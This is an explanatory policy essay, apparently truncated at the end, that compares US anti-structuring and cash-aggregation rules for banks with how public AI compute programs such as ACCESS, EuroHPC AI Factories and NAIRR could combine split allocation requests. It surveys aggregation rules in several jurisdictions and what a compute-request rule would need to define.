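# Anti-structuring rules in banking as a model for combining split requests for public AI compute

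## Reporting thresholds and why people split requests

A reporting threshold is an amount above which someone has to tell an authority about a transaction. Under the best-known one in the United States, a bank must send the government a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Some customers split their cash into smaller transactions to avoid the report. Lawyers call this structuring, and it is a federal crime even when the customer earned the money lawfully.

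Governments in the United States and Europe give researchers and companies time on large shared computers, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI work needs, and they review requests above certain thresholds more closely. An applicant can try to avoid the closer review by splitting one large request into several small ones, much as a bank customer splits a deposit. The banking rules against splitting are old and detailed, which makes them a natural source of ideas. However, anyone may deposit lawful cash, and the bank's report does not delay the deposit, whereas researchers have no right to public computing time and must apply to a program that can refuse them.

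### What US banks report

The Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has since amended, requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports on certain transactions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the act.

Whether a bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) depends only on the amount of cash. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* (2009), a leaflet that banks can give to customers, explains that a bank files a CTR for any cash transaction over $10,000, and for several that total more than $10,000 in a single day. This applies whether the person is acting for himself or for somebody else. The bank must take identifying details, such as a Social Security number and a driver's license, even from a person who has no account there. The customer's reasons for the transaction do not affect the filing. A CTR is not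 an accusation, and the leaflet points out that large cash transactions are not illegal.

The suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgment. A bank files one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction is unlawful or that the customer designed it to evade reporting. SARs also have dollar minimums, generally $5,000 or $2,000 depending on the kind of institution. Someone who keeps a deposit under $10,000 to avoid a routine currency transaction report (CTR) may cause the bank to file a SAR instead, which many customers probably do not expect. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, structuring remains one of the suspected crimes that banks most often report on SARs.

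The $10,000 figure dates from the Act's early years, and pressure to raise it is growing. In July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, about it, and she replied that senior Treasury officials may act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher thresholds for both reports. The department might also consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the SAR floors to $10,000 and $3,000. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), a law firm's note on the bill, says it is meant to reduce reports on small sums so that banks can concentrate on larger and perhaps riskier ones.

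### How researchers get public computing time

An allocation grants a named project computing time on a shared machine. The principal investigator (PI) is the researcher who applies for the allocation and is responsible for its use. Most programs sort allocations into tiers, each with its own maximum size and level of review.

ACCESS, the US program for academic computing, is a good example. Funded by the National Science Foundation, it gives researchers access to supercomputers at universities and other centers. ACCESS applies the same review criteria to every request but scrutinizes larger requests more closely. In the three lower tiers it awards credits, a common currency that the principal investigator exchanges for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out the tiers as follows.

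| Tier | Ceiling | What the PI writes | Review | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | An overview | Check of eligibility and of the fit with the machine | Any time |
| Discover | 1.5 million credits | One page | Check of eligibility and of the fit with the machine | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million credits | Up to three pages | Merit review by a panel | Any time |
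| Maximize | No general ceiling | Up to ten pages | Merit review by a panel | Every six months |

The requirements increase most at the last step. Besides the ten pages, ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* requires up to five pages of data on how fast the applicant's code runs and how much machine time the work will need. The PI must also disclose what other computers the team could use. A request that omits either the performance data or the disclosure can be rejected.

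Larger requests also take longer to decide. According to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, Explore requests often get an answer in less than 24 hours. A panel reviews Maximize requests only twice a year. The summer 2026 window closed on July 31, and the next opens on December 15 for awards that start on April 1, 2027. A PI who discovered in August that a project needed more than 3 million credits would wait about eight months for a Maximize award.

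Delay and paperwork seem to be stronger reasons to keep requests small than the risk of refusal. In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor), and the average project got 90% of what it had asked for. That average appears to cover only the projects that won something, so it may make applicants' chances look better than they were. When the panel recommends far more time than the machines can supply, a formula cuts large awards more than small ones, which is another reason to keep requests small.

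Europe has a clearer threshold. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body that funds supercomputers, runs a network of AI Factories that give companies computing time for AI work. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* reserve the "Large Scale" mode for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, roughly 70 GPUs running for a month. According to the page of LUMI, one of the supercomputers in the network, entry-level "Playground" users get access within two working days, and "Fast Lane" applicants, who may ask for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, get approval within four. Large Scale applicants have to wait for a cut-off date. The time is free, but EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* state that everyone has to apply and that each call sets its own conditions for review.

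### A report and a permission

When a customer deposits $15,000 in cash, the bank accepts the money and files a currency transaction report (CTR), and no official has to approve the deposit. An ACCESS allocation, by contrast, is a decision about a scarce resource. Before the computing starts, reviewers can reduce a request, move it to another machine, send it down to a lower tier or reject it. Even in the lower tiers, ACCESS releases at most half of the credits at the outset, and the principal investigator has to file a progress report to get the rest.

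A bank customer who splits a deposit avoids a record in a government database, while a principal investigator who splits a compute request avoids a longer proposal, a wait, and some chance of getting less machine time. When a deposit is split, the harm is that the government loses information, whereas a split request can take machine time from other projects without the review that should have come first.

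The difference also gives a computing program a remedy that the CTR rule does not provide. If two requests look like halves of one project, the program can treat them as one or decline the second, without proving what the PI intended. A bank may also turn a customer away, but the CTR rule does not require it to. Mistakes do more harm in computing, however, because wrongly combining two laboratories' requests may cause one of them to lose months of work, while wrongly combining two people's deposits only produces an unnecessary form.

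### Why a threshold invites splitting

People have the same incentive to split wherever a public threshold triggers a charge or scrutiny. Suppose any amount above a threshold *T* draws scrutiny, which imposes a burden of *c* in money, time or worry. Someone with a total of *X* can avoid it by splitting the total into *n* pieces, each at or below *T*, where *n* is *X*/*T* rounded up. If each extra piece adds a burden of *s*, splitting is worthwhile whenever (*n* − 1)*s* is less than *c*.

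In FinCEN's leaflet, a man named John sells his truck for $15,000 in cash. His *n* is two, and *s* is one more trip to the bank. For a startup with 90,000 GPU-hours of work and a 50,000-hour threshold, *n* is also two, and *s* is a second short application. Someone with twenty times the threshold would need twenty pieces, which would be a lot of trouble and hard to hide. The temptation to split should therefore be strongest for people whose totals are not far above the threshold.

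*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive. This fits the arithmetic, since customers have no reason to evade a threshold that banks ignore. However, it is a single episode, and it concerns cash. The tier rules show why a PI might want to split a request, but not how many PIs do.

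One response is aggregation, which means adding the pieces together and testing the total. Where it works, people gain nothing by splitting. If John deposits $7,500 with one employee in the morning and $7,500 with another in the afternoon, a bank that totals his cash for the day counts $15,000 and files the CTR anyway.

Aggregation catches split transactions only within the period and the institutions it covers. In the leaflet's second example, Jane needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business, so she cashes a $9,000 check on Monday and another on Tuesday. Neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so adding up each day's cash triggers no report. A person or software has to look for the pattern separately, and a bank that finds it usually files a SAR.

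A government can also punish splitting, as US law does with up to five years in prison for the basic offense. If the chance of being caught is *p* and the penalty is *F*, the expected burden of splitting is (*n* − 1)*s* + *pF*. The last term is small if either *p* or *F* is small, so even a heavy penalty deters little when nobody checks for splitting. In a permission system, *F* can be the loss of the allocation, which a program can impose without a criminal law.

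People often have honest reasons for making several small transactions. A shop may bank its takings every evening, and ACCESS itself suggests that a PI who will eventually need a Maximize award should begin with a smaller project while waiting for the next round. The federal definition of structuring that FFIEC quotes therefore includes motive, covering a person who conducts transactions "for the purpose of evading" the CTR requirement. Punishing someone for structuring requires knowing that motive, but adding up the amounts does not.

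### How AI policy borrowed the word

Writers on AI policy became interested in structuring because they wanted thresholds of their own. Regulators are drawn to computing power, or compute, as a proxy for what an AI system can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, it uses.

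The idea of applying banking rules to AI compute goes back at least to October 2023. That month, Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Drawing on banks' experience, they warned that developers might split a large project into sub-projects that each fall below the reporting threshold, which they called structuring.

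Two months later the same pair, Heim and Egan (2023), used the word in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, which was asking how to treat foreign customers who rent export-controlled chips through the cloud. They were describing customers who spread their workloads over several cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) took up the comparison with money laundering and added that a single company can fairly easily spot a training run spread over its own data centers, but no company can see the whole run when it is split between several of them.

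*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "compute structuring" to mean dividing a training run into smaller workloads and running them in parallel at different cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, define it more broadly, as splitting or modifying workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". Their definition keeps the banking law's emphasis on purpose. It also covers disguising a workload, such as making a training run look like a weather simulation, even if the developer doesn't split it.

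Heim and Egan were writing about commercial clouds and very large training runs. They supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, taken from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. By their estimate, a run of that size would take at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. That is about 69 million GPU-hours, nearly 1,400 times the EuroHPC threshold. In the scheme they propose, the customer pays for the compute, and the cloud company's main duty is to check who the customer is and report high-risk cases. This is closer to a bank's reporting duties than to an ACCESS allocation. A public program starts with more information than a cloud company because it has a named PI's application and, for all but the smallest requests, a written plan of the work.

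## How banks add related cash transactions together

Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a US bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they add up to more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 paid out, during one business day. The quoted wording is from *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026.

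### The parts of the rule

The bank has to count all of its domestic branches, and any facility that holds their records, wherever it is, as one institution. A bank that keeps its ledgers abroad therefore still has to add up its American deposits. The total excludes cash deposited at foreign branches.

A bank counts a transaction toward a person's total if that person makes it or someone else makes it for them. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of an employee who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 in his employer's. A bank that is aware of both deposits has to file a currency transaction report (CTR) because the same person brought in $11,000, even though the money has two owners. Two people can also share a total. In FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992),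 a woman withdraws $4,000 from a joint savings account and her husband withdraws $7,000 from the same teller that day. The teller realizes that the couple have withdrawn more than $10,000 and prepares a report.

The bank totals cash in and cash out separately and does not subtract one from the other. A customer who deposits $8,000 and withdraws $8,000 on the same day stays under the threshold on both totals. If a customer deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank files a CTR, even though the account has grown by only $7,000.

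A bank's business day is the day on which it normally posts a transaction to the customer's account, and this can differ from the calendar day. When a customer drops off cash at night, over a weekend or on a holiday, the bank counts it toward the next business day.

The duty to add transactions together depends on what the bank knows. In the 1992 ruling, FinCEN defined this as anything a partner, director, officer or employee knows, and anything an existing automated or manual system at the bank allows it to add up. A bank whose software totals each account's cash every night therefore knows those totals even if no employee reads them. In one of the ruling's examples, an internal auditor reviewing the previous day's transactions finds five deposits at three offices, totaling $25,000, to the account of a department store that was exempt only up to $17,000 a day. The bank has to file a CTR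 even though the day is over and its tellers may not remember who brought the cash. If it makes a reasonable effort to find the missing details and can't, it may leave them blank.

Read literally, the word "existing" in the definition means that a bank does not have to build a system it lacks, so a bank with poor records may know and report less than a bank with good ones. But other rules require banks to monitor accounts for suspicious activity, which gives them a reason to build such systems, and most banks probably have the necessary software by now.

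### A weekend at two branches

Suppose a restaurant company has one account at a bank with two branches. Ana owns the restaurant and Ben manages it. Over a long weekend, they handle the following cash for the company.

| When | Who and where | Cash in | Cash out | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Ana, Main Street counter | $6,000 | | Friday |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Ben, airport branch night box | $4,500 | | Monday |
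| Saturday, 10 p.m. | Ana, Main Street night box | $3,800 | | Monday |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Ben, airport branch counter | $2,500 | | Monday |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | Ana, Main Street counter | | $7,000 | Monday |

Friday's deposits total $6,000, and the bank reports nothing. On Monday, deposits total $10,800 and the withdrawal is $7,000, so the bank files a CTR for the $10,800. Neither Ana nor Ben brought in $10,000 over the whole period, and neither branch received that much. Monday's deposits pass the threshold because all of the cash was for one company and both branches belong to one bank. The withdrawal is too small to report, and the bank does not subtract it from the deposits.

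Small changes alter the result. If Saturday's night-box deposit had been $3,000, Monday's total would be exactly $10,000, and the bank would not have to report it, because the rule covers only totals above $10,000. If the bank went by calendar days, Friday's total would be $10,500 and Monday's only $2,500, so the report would cover different cash. If Ben had taken Friday night's $4,500 to another bank, neither bank would file a report.

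The knowledge condition also matters here. The bank can tell from the account whose money it is adding up, but it may not know who used the night box. Suppose Ben also deposits $4,000 of his own on Monday. That brings the total he has carried in to $11,000, which should trigger a report. But the tellers have seen him with only $6,500, and unless the bank can tell that he also made the night deposit, it doesn't have the knowledge the rule requires.

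### Agents and common owners

A money transmitter sends money for its customers and often works through agents. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) considers a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a licensed transmitter on the same day, asking both to wire it to the same person. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the transmitter knows about both. FinCEN ruled that a financial institution includes its agents as well as its branches. The transmitter had therefore taken in $14,000, and it had to file the CTR because it was the one that knew the total.

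Sending the money to two different recipients would not have changed the answer, because the total for cash in doesn't depend on who receives the money. Recipients do matter when cash is paid out, so an agent who pays a single recipient the full $14,000 in cash has to file a CTR for that payment too.

The outcome is less clear if nobody at the transmitter has connected the two payments. In a note to its 2012 guidance, FinCEN cited an older ruling that treats an agent's knowledge of multiple transactions as the bank's own. That ruling covers one agent who takes both payments, but it does not obviously cover two agents who each know about only one. A transmitter whose computers receive both orders would seem to have knowledge under the 1992 definition, while one that relies on paper slips in two shops might not.

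It is harder to decide whether to combine transactions by companies with a common owner. In law a corporation is a person separate from its shareholders, so FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even when one individual owns them all. A bank can set this presumption aside if information it obtains in the ordinary course of business shows that the companies are not run separately. FinCEN gives three examples of such signs: the same employees staff both businesses at the same address, one company's account is repeatedly used to pay another's expenses, or the business accounts are repeatedly used to pay the owner's personal expenses. An earlier ruling, in 2001, dealt with an owner of three companies who habitually used one company's money to pay the others' bills.

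In an example from the 2012 guidance, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. The bank has already concluded that they are not independent. When an employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should file a CTR for $11,000 that lists both companies. It should also keep combining the two companies' cash transactions from then on.

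The presumption leaves a lot of room for splitting. Suppose someone owns four car washes through four properly separate companies, and each company deposits $9,000 on the same day. If four employees bring the cash, the bank files no CTR on the $36,000. If the owner brings it all himself, the bank has to file, because the presumption only covers whose money it is, and he made all four deposits.

A compute program could face a similar problem with two startups that share a founder. FinCEN's signs of joint operation would apply fairly well, since startups can also share staff, an address and money. FinCEN's presumption that separately incorporated businesses are independent is harder to justify for compute, because it rests on company law and a compute program can define an applicant differently.

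### How other rules combine payments

Other rules use different periods and different links between payments. Some of them cover splitting that a US bank would miss.

| Rule | Amount | Period | What links the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | More than $10,000 in, or out | One business day | The same person makes them, or they are for the same person |
| US casinos | More than $10,000 in, or out | One gaming day | As for banks |
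| US trades | More than $10,000 received | 24 hours, or longer for connected payments | The same buyer or buyer's agent |
| Canada | C$10,000 or more received | 24 hours | As for US banks, or the same beneficiary |
| European Union, from July 2027 | €10,000 or more | No single fixed period | Similar origin, destination and purpose |

A casino that never closes defines its gaming day as the 24 hours by which it keeps its books, so chips bought shortly before and shortly after midnight will often count toward the same total. The casino regulation, which FindLaw's *Aggregation* reproduces, also defines knowledge in its own text. A casino has knowledge if any employee, acting within the scope of the job, knows about the transactions, including from examining the casino's books, logs or computer records. This may be narrower in one respect than FinCEN's definition for banks, since a casino employee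 apparently must have examined the records, whereas a bank has knowledge if its system can add up the amounts. Neither definition covers a gambler who divides his cash between two unrelated casinos.

Car dealers, jewelers and other businesses that report cash under 31 CFR 1010.330 must look back much further than banks do. They combine all cash received from one buyer within 24 hours, and also payments further apart if they know, or have reason to know, that the payments belong to a connected series. When a customer pays in installments, the seller adds up the payments for up to a year after the first. If someone pays $4,000 in cash toward a car in each of January, February and March, the March payment takes the total past the threshold, and the dealer has 15 days to report the $12,000.

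A bank would not combine those three payments. The dealer can because they all belong to one sale, while no single transaction links a series of deposits. In this respect, a research project that requests computing time in several rounds is more like the car sale than the deposits. The trade rule still does not cover a buyer who spreads his purchases over several dealers.

Canadian institutions combine the cash they receive for the same beneficiary within 24 hours, even when different people bring it. If three friends each bring a money transmitter C$4,000 for the same recipient one afternoon, and the transmitter knows this, it has to report C$12,000. Under the US rule, the transmitter would total each friend's cash separately unless it knew that they were acting for one person. The Canadian rule makes it harder to avoid a report by using helpers, but it also produces some reports about relatives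 who happen to send money to the same person. Each institution fixes in advance when its 24 hours begin, so a customer who learns the cut-off can keep two deposits from being combined by making one before it and one after. The rule also doesn't cover withdrawals.

The European Union leaves more to judgment. Its new anti-money-laundering regulation requires firms to check a customer with whom they have no continuing relationship if he makes a transaction of €10,000 or more, either at once or through linked transactions. Transactions are linked if they have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or share other relevant features, over a period of time. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must turn this definition into criteria that firms can use, and its *Consultation Paper on Criteria and Thresholds* proposed draft criteria in February 2026. The regulation applies from July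 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

The European test can link payments across several days and several people, which a daily total for one person cannot. However, clerks and computer programs will both find it much harder to judge whether two payments have a similar purpose than to add them up. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) told AMLA that the draft creates significant legal and operational uncertainty, and asked that firms be free to use the criteria as signs of risk, without each one automatically triggering a duty. A mistake would usually mean only an unnecessary identity check for the customer.

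### Checking who owns a company

A bank must notice that two companies are connected before it can ask whether they are run as one, and ownership records help it do so. Since 2018, the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule has required banks to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define these as each person who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Each company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners.

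To apply the 25% test, the bank has to add up each person's holdings. In one of FinCEN's examples, Betty holds 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total is 36⅔%, so the bank has to record her. It doesn't have to record two other investors, who hold 16⅔% each. People can also stay under this threshold by splitting ownership. If five partners hold 20% each, the bank has to record only the person who runs the company.

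The bank collects each owner's name, date of birth, address and identification number. It can use these to find other customers with the same owner, then check their staff, addresses and payments for signs of joint operation. FinCEN has not required this search. When asked whether banks must cross-check ownership records to comply with the aggregation rule, it repeated the presumption that commonly owned businesses operate separately and said banks should not combine their cash without indications to the contrary. A bank doesn't normally list a company's beneficial owners on the CTR unless it knows that the transaction was on their behalf. Shared ownership is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the bank needs evidence from how people use the accounts to justify combining them.

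The records also depend heavily on what customers tell the bank. A bank may rely on what a company's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the information. FinCEN bars a company from naming a straw man as its owner, but it makes the company responsible for naming the right people. Banks have also lost a possible source for checking these answers. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the administration has eliminated most US reporting of beneficial ownership, although banks must still make their own checks.

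A nonprofit generally has no owners, so the bank records only a person who controls it. This makes the method less useful for academic computing, because knowing who runs a university is very little help in telling whether two of its laboratories are working on the same project. Ownership would be more informative for startups that apply for public computing time.

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the CDD Rule. The most relevant one here concerns the original requirement that a bank identify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens another account. FinCEN relaxed this requirement by order in February 2026, and the proposal would make that relief permanent, according to *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. A bank would identify the owners when the company opens its first account,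 and again only if it learned of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information or if its own risk procedures called for another check.

The other two changes follow from an executive order by President Trump, and WilmerHale calls them more politically controversial. FinCEN would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors warrant it. It would also bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

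FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers, according to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. FinCEN assumed that each institution opens 1.5 such accounts per business day, but concedes that it had limited information. The figure also includes companies' first accounts, for which banks would still have to identify the owners, so it does not show how many checks would end.

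The proposal would probably do little harm to a bank's ability to link accounts, since the bank would keep the names from the first check. But the bank would lose a regular chance to learn that a company has changed hands. Someone who buys a company that already has an account might go unnoticed for longer, especially if the account's activity stays the same. The aggregation rule would not change, because the proposal covers only the identification of beneficial owners.

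### Other banks and other days

A bank has to combine only its own transactions from a single business day, even if it knows how all its customers are connected. Someone with $45,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 at each of five unrelated banks on Monday, and none of them will have to file a CTR. He can also spread the money over several days at one bank, as Jane did with her two checks.

When a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at each of five banks, each bank sees only its own deposit. FinCEN can't work out the total from currency transaction reports, because banks don't file them on deposits of that size. A rule that combined cash across banks would need a shared record of small transactions, which would mean collecting far more data about ordinary customers than the government collects now.

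When someone splits cash deposits over several days at one bank, that bank has all the information it needs to add them together. Totaling deposits over a longer period would catch him, but it would also catch many honest businesses. A corner shop that deposits $500 in cash every business day would pass $10,000 on the 21st day, so if banks applied the same threshold to monthly totals, they would file reports on shops with quite modest takings. Raising the threshold along with the period would avoid some of these reports, but it would also give people more room to split.

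The Bank Secrecy Act relies on suspicious activity reports (SARs) and the crime of structuring to address both gaps. Structuring includes splitting cash transactions among several banks or over several days.

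## How public compute programs combine requests, and what a full rule must define

Public compute programs have nothing quite like a bank's daily total. In the United States, the closest rules limit how many projects a researcher may hold. Under ACCESS's policies, a principal investigator (PI) can generally have one project for each grant awarded through merit review, in which experts judge the quality of the research. The PI may also combine similar work from several grants into one project. A PI with no such grant should put all of their research into a single request.

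ACCESS says that researchers who collaborate closely, such as those on a set of linked National Science Foundation (NSF) awards, should file one joint request, with one as principal investigator (PI) and the others as co-PIs. It doesn't define close collaboration, so two laboratories that share a model have to judge for themselves whether the rule covers them.

ACCESS allows several requests in each of the three lower tiers but generally only one in Maximize, the top tier. However, a review panel can advise a PI to divide a large proposal into separate lines of work, and a PI with a Maximize award may hold a smaller project for a different grant. A PI can also keep separate projects for teaching or for a science gateway, a service through which other researchers run their jobs.

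ACCESS does keep a running total within a single project. The credit ceiling covers the project's whole life, either the length of the grant or, for unfunded work, up to five years. When a PI moves a project up a tier, ACCESS reduces the first installment of the new award by the credits already used. Credits can't move between projects, so someone with several projects can't pool leftover credits.

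ACCESS also will not give an allocation to a PI who has no substantive role in the project, and a PI may not simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher. A bank, by contrast, accepts cash from a messenger and counts it toward the owner's total as well. According to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), PIs and users also need an institutional affiliation and a matching email address. This makes it hard for one person to apply under several names, though colleagues could still apply on each other's behalf.

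### Three grants and three projects

Suppose a PI has three merit-reviewed grants. She may hold a Discover project for each, with up to 1.5 million credits per project and 4.5 million in total. No panel reviews these projects, but a panel would have to review a single request for more than 1.5 million credits. If she requested all 4.5 million at once, she would have to apply to Maximize, which requires a long proposal and takes requests every six months.

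Splitting the request saves her little writing. She gets half of the credits with three one-page descriptions, and the rest after submitting three progress reports of up to three pages each. That makes up to 12 pages, against up to 15 for a Maximize request. She mainly avoids the panel and the wait, since ACCESS typically decides on the smaller requests within two weeks.

ACCESS permits all of this, so she isn't evading anything. One aim of the Discover tier is to let researchers complete their grant work with minimal effort, and experts have already reviewed each of her grants. The limit also works without adding requests together, because each extra project requires another grant. Here *s*, the burden of one more piece, is a grant proposal that takes months to write and may well fail, and nobody would go through that just to avoid a review panel.

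The limit is flawed because the level of review depends on how funders happen to divide their money into grants. A colleague doing the same work under one large grant would face the panel. If all three of the PI's projects contributed to one model, ACCESS could check each request against the aims of its own grant, but its policies don't require anyone to add the three requests together.

ACCESS wrote these rules to share scarce machines fairly and use them well. It promises to enforce the tier limits strictly "to maintain fairness across the community". Its reviewers consider the method, the research plan, the efficient use of the machine and the fit with any supporting grant. They do not assess whether a trained model could be dangerous. ACCESS also has a security rule that bars users with ties to certain listed foreign organizations, whatever the size of their request.

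### Europe's AI Factories and the NAIRR pilot

In Europe, the public pages on the AI Factories list no limit on repeat or parallel requests. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) lets companies apply at any time for a small allocation, and EuroHPC JU takes applications in order of arrival with no competitive selection. *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, also from EuroHPC JU, limits an allocation to three months. Both restrict a request to a single supercomputer. EuroHPC JU refers applicants to each call's terms of reference and a general access policy for detailed conditions, and these may contain a limit on the number of requests.

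If they don't, a startup could take the full 50,000 GPU-hours every three months and receive 200,000 in a year, four times the Large Scale threshold. But startups probably have only a modest incentive to do this, because Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month. A startup that applies in the proper tier waits at most about two weeks for the next cut-off, plus evaluation time.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a US program led by the NSF, gives researchers computing time for AI work. In mid-2024, NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request, either for one machine or in total, and no limit on repeat proposals. Proposals could be up to three pages long, whatever the size of the request. The program had no tiers, so applicants had no threshold to stay under, although sending several proposals might still have improved their odds of winning something.

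The instructions for the first call, also from the NAIRR Pilot, set no limit on parallel proposals either, though later calls may differ. Applicants had to state whether their computation could run in pieces on several machines, which would help the program place it wherever there was room. Splitting a workload can therefore be what a program wants. The call gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI, but its criteria did not include whether a project could itself be dangerous.

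### How rules for commercial compute count

People concerned about AI's dangers have done more to work out how to add compute together, mostly for commercial clouds. In the know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, a cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's operations. It could calculate this from its bills, since it charges by the chip-hour, without looking at the customer's code or data. The company would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. The company would also be responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers.

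The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower duty on January 29, 2024, and apparently has not made it final. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would carry out two executive orders, the 2023 order on AI, which has been revoked, and a 2021 order that rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026), so the department could probably still finish the part about identifying customers.

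The proposal would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owns at least 25% of such a customer. These duties don't apply if the customer and all its owners are American. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in a summary on its website that other industries already have similar know-your-customer requirements.

Cloud companies would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty would depend on "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. A company that deliberately avoided finding out could therefore still have knowledge.

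A different US rule does add compute together, and it took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) issued it to stop foreign companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely in third countries. US export controls did not previously bar such remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) already required, as one condition for exporting certain advanced chips to China, that the final recipient use KYC procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users.

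Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, explains how the November rule counts computing power. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips. The count covers one data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule simply by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. The method for adding up the compute of separate customers is less clear, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment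 on it before January 19, 2027.

The EU AI Act counts training compute by model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data in that total. Spreading a training run over three clouds and a year therefore gives the same total as doing it on one cloud in a month. Developers calculate the total themselves, and the authorities depend heavily on them to do so honestly.

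### Two cases and six choices

Two invented cases help show what each choice in a rule would do. In the first, Dr. Osei runs a laboratory with four doctoral students. Each student leads an Explore project with a ceiling of 400,000 credits, and Osei is a co-PI on all four because ACCESS requires a student's advisor to be one. The four ceilings add up to 1.6 million credits, slightly more than a PI can get in one request without panel review. The students may be writing four unrelated theses or taking turns training one model.

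In the second case, a group in Ohio and a group in Iowa have no members or grants in common, and each has a Discover project of 1.5 million credits. Both may have downloaded the same public model, which the Ohio group is adapting to read X-rays and the Iowa group to recognize crop diseases. Or the Ohio group may train a new model halfway and hand it to the Iowa group to finish.

A good rule would combine the students' projects, or the two groups' projects, when they are building one model, and treat them separately otherwise. The table compares the choices in the banking rule with those that seem to suit a public compute program.

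| What the rule must define | Bank | Public compute program |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars of cash | Credits or GPU-hours, including pending requests |
| Period | One business day | The past 12 months, plus older credits not yet spent |
| Person or group | Whoever brings the cash or owns it | Investigators and, for companies, owners |
| Relatedness | No test beyond the person | Work on the same model, or work that needs the other project's unpublished results |
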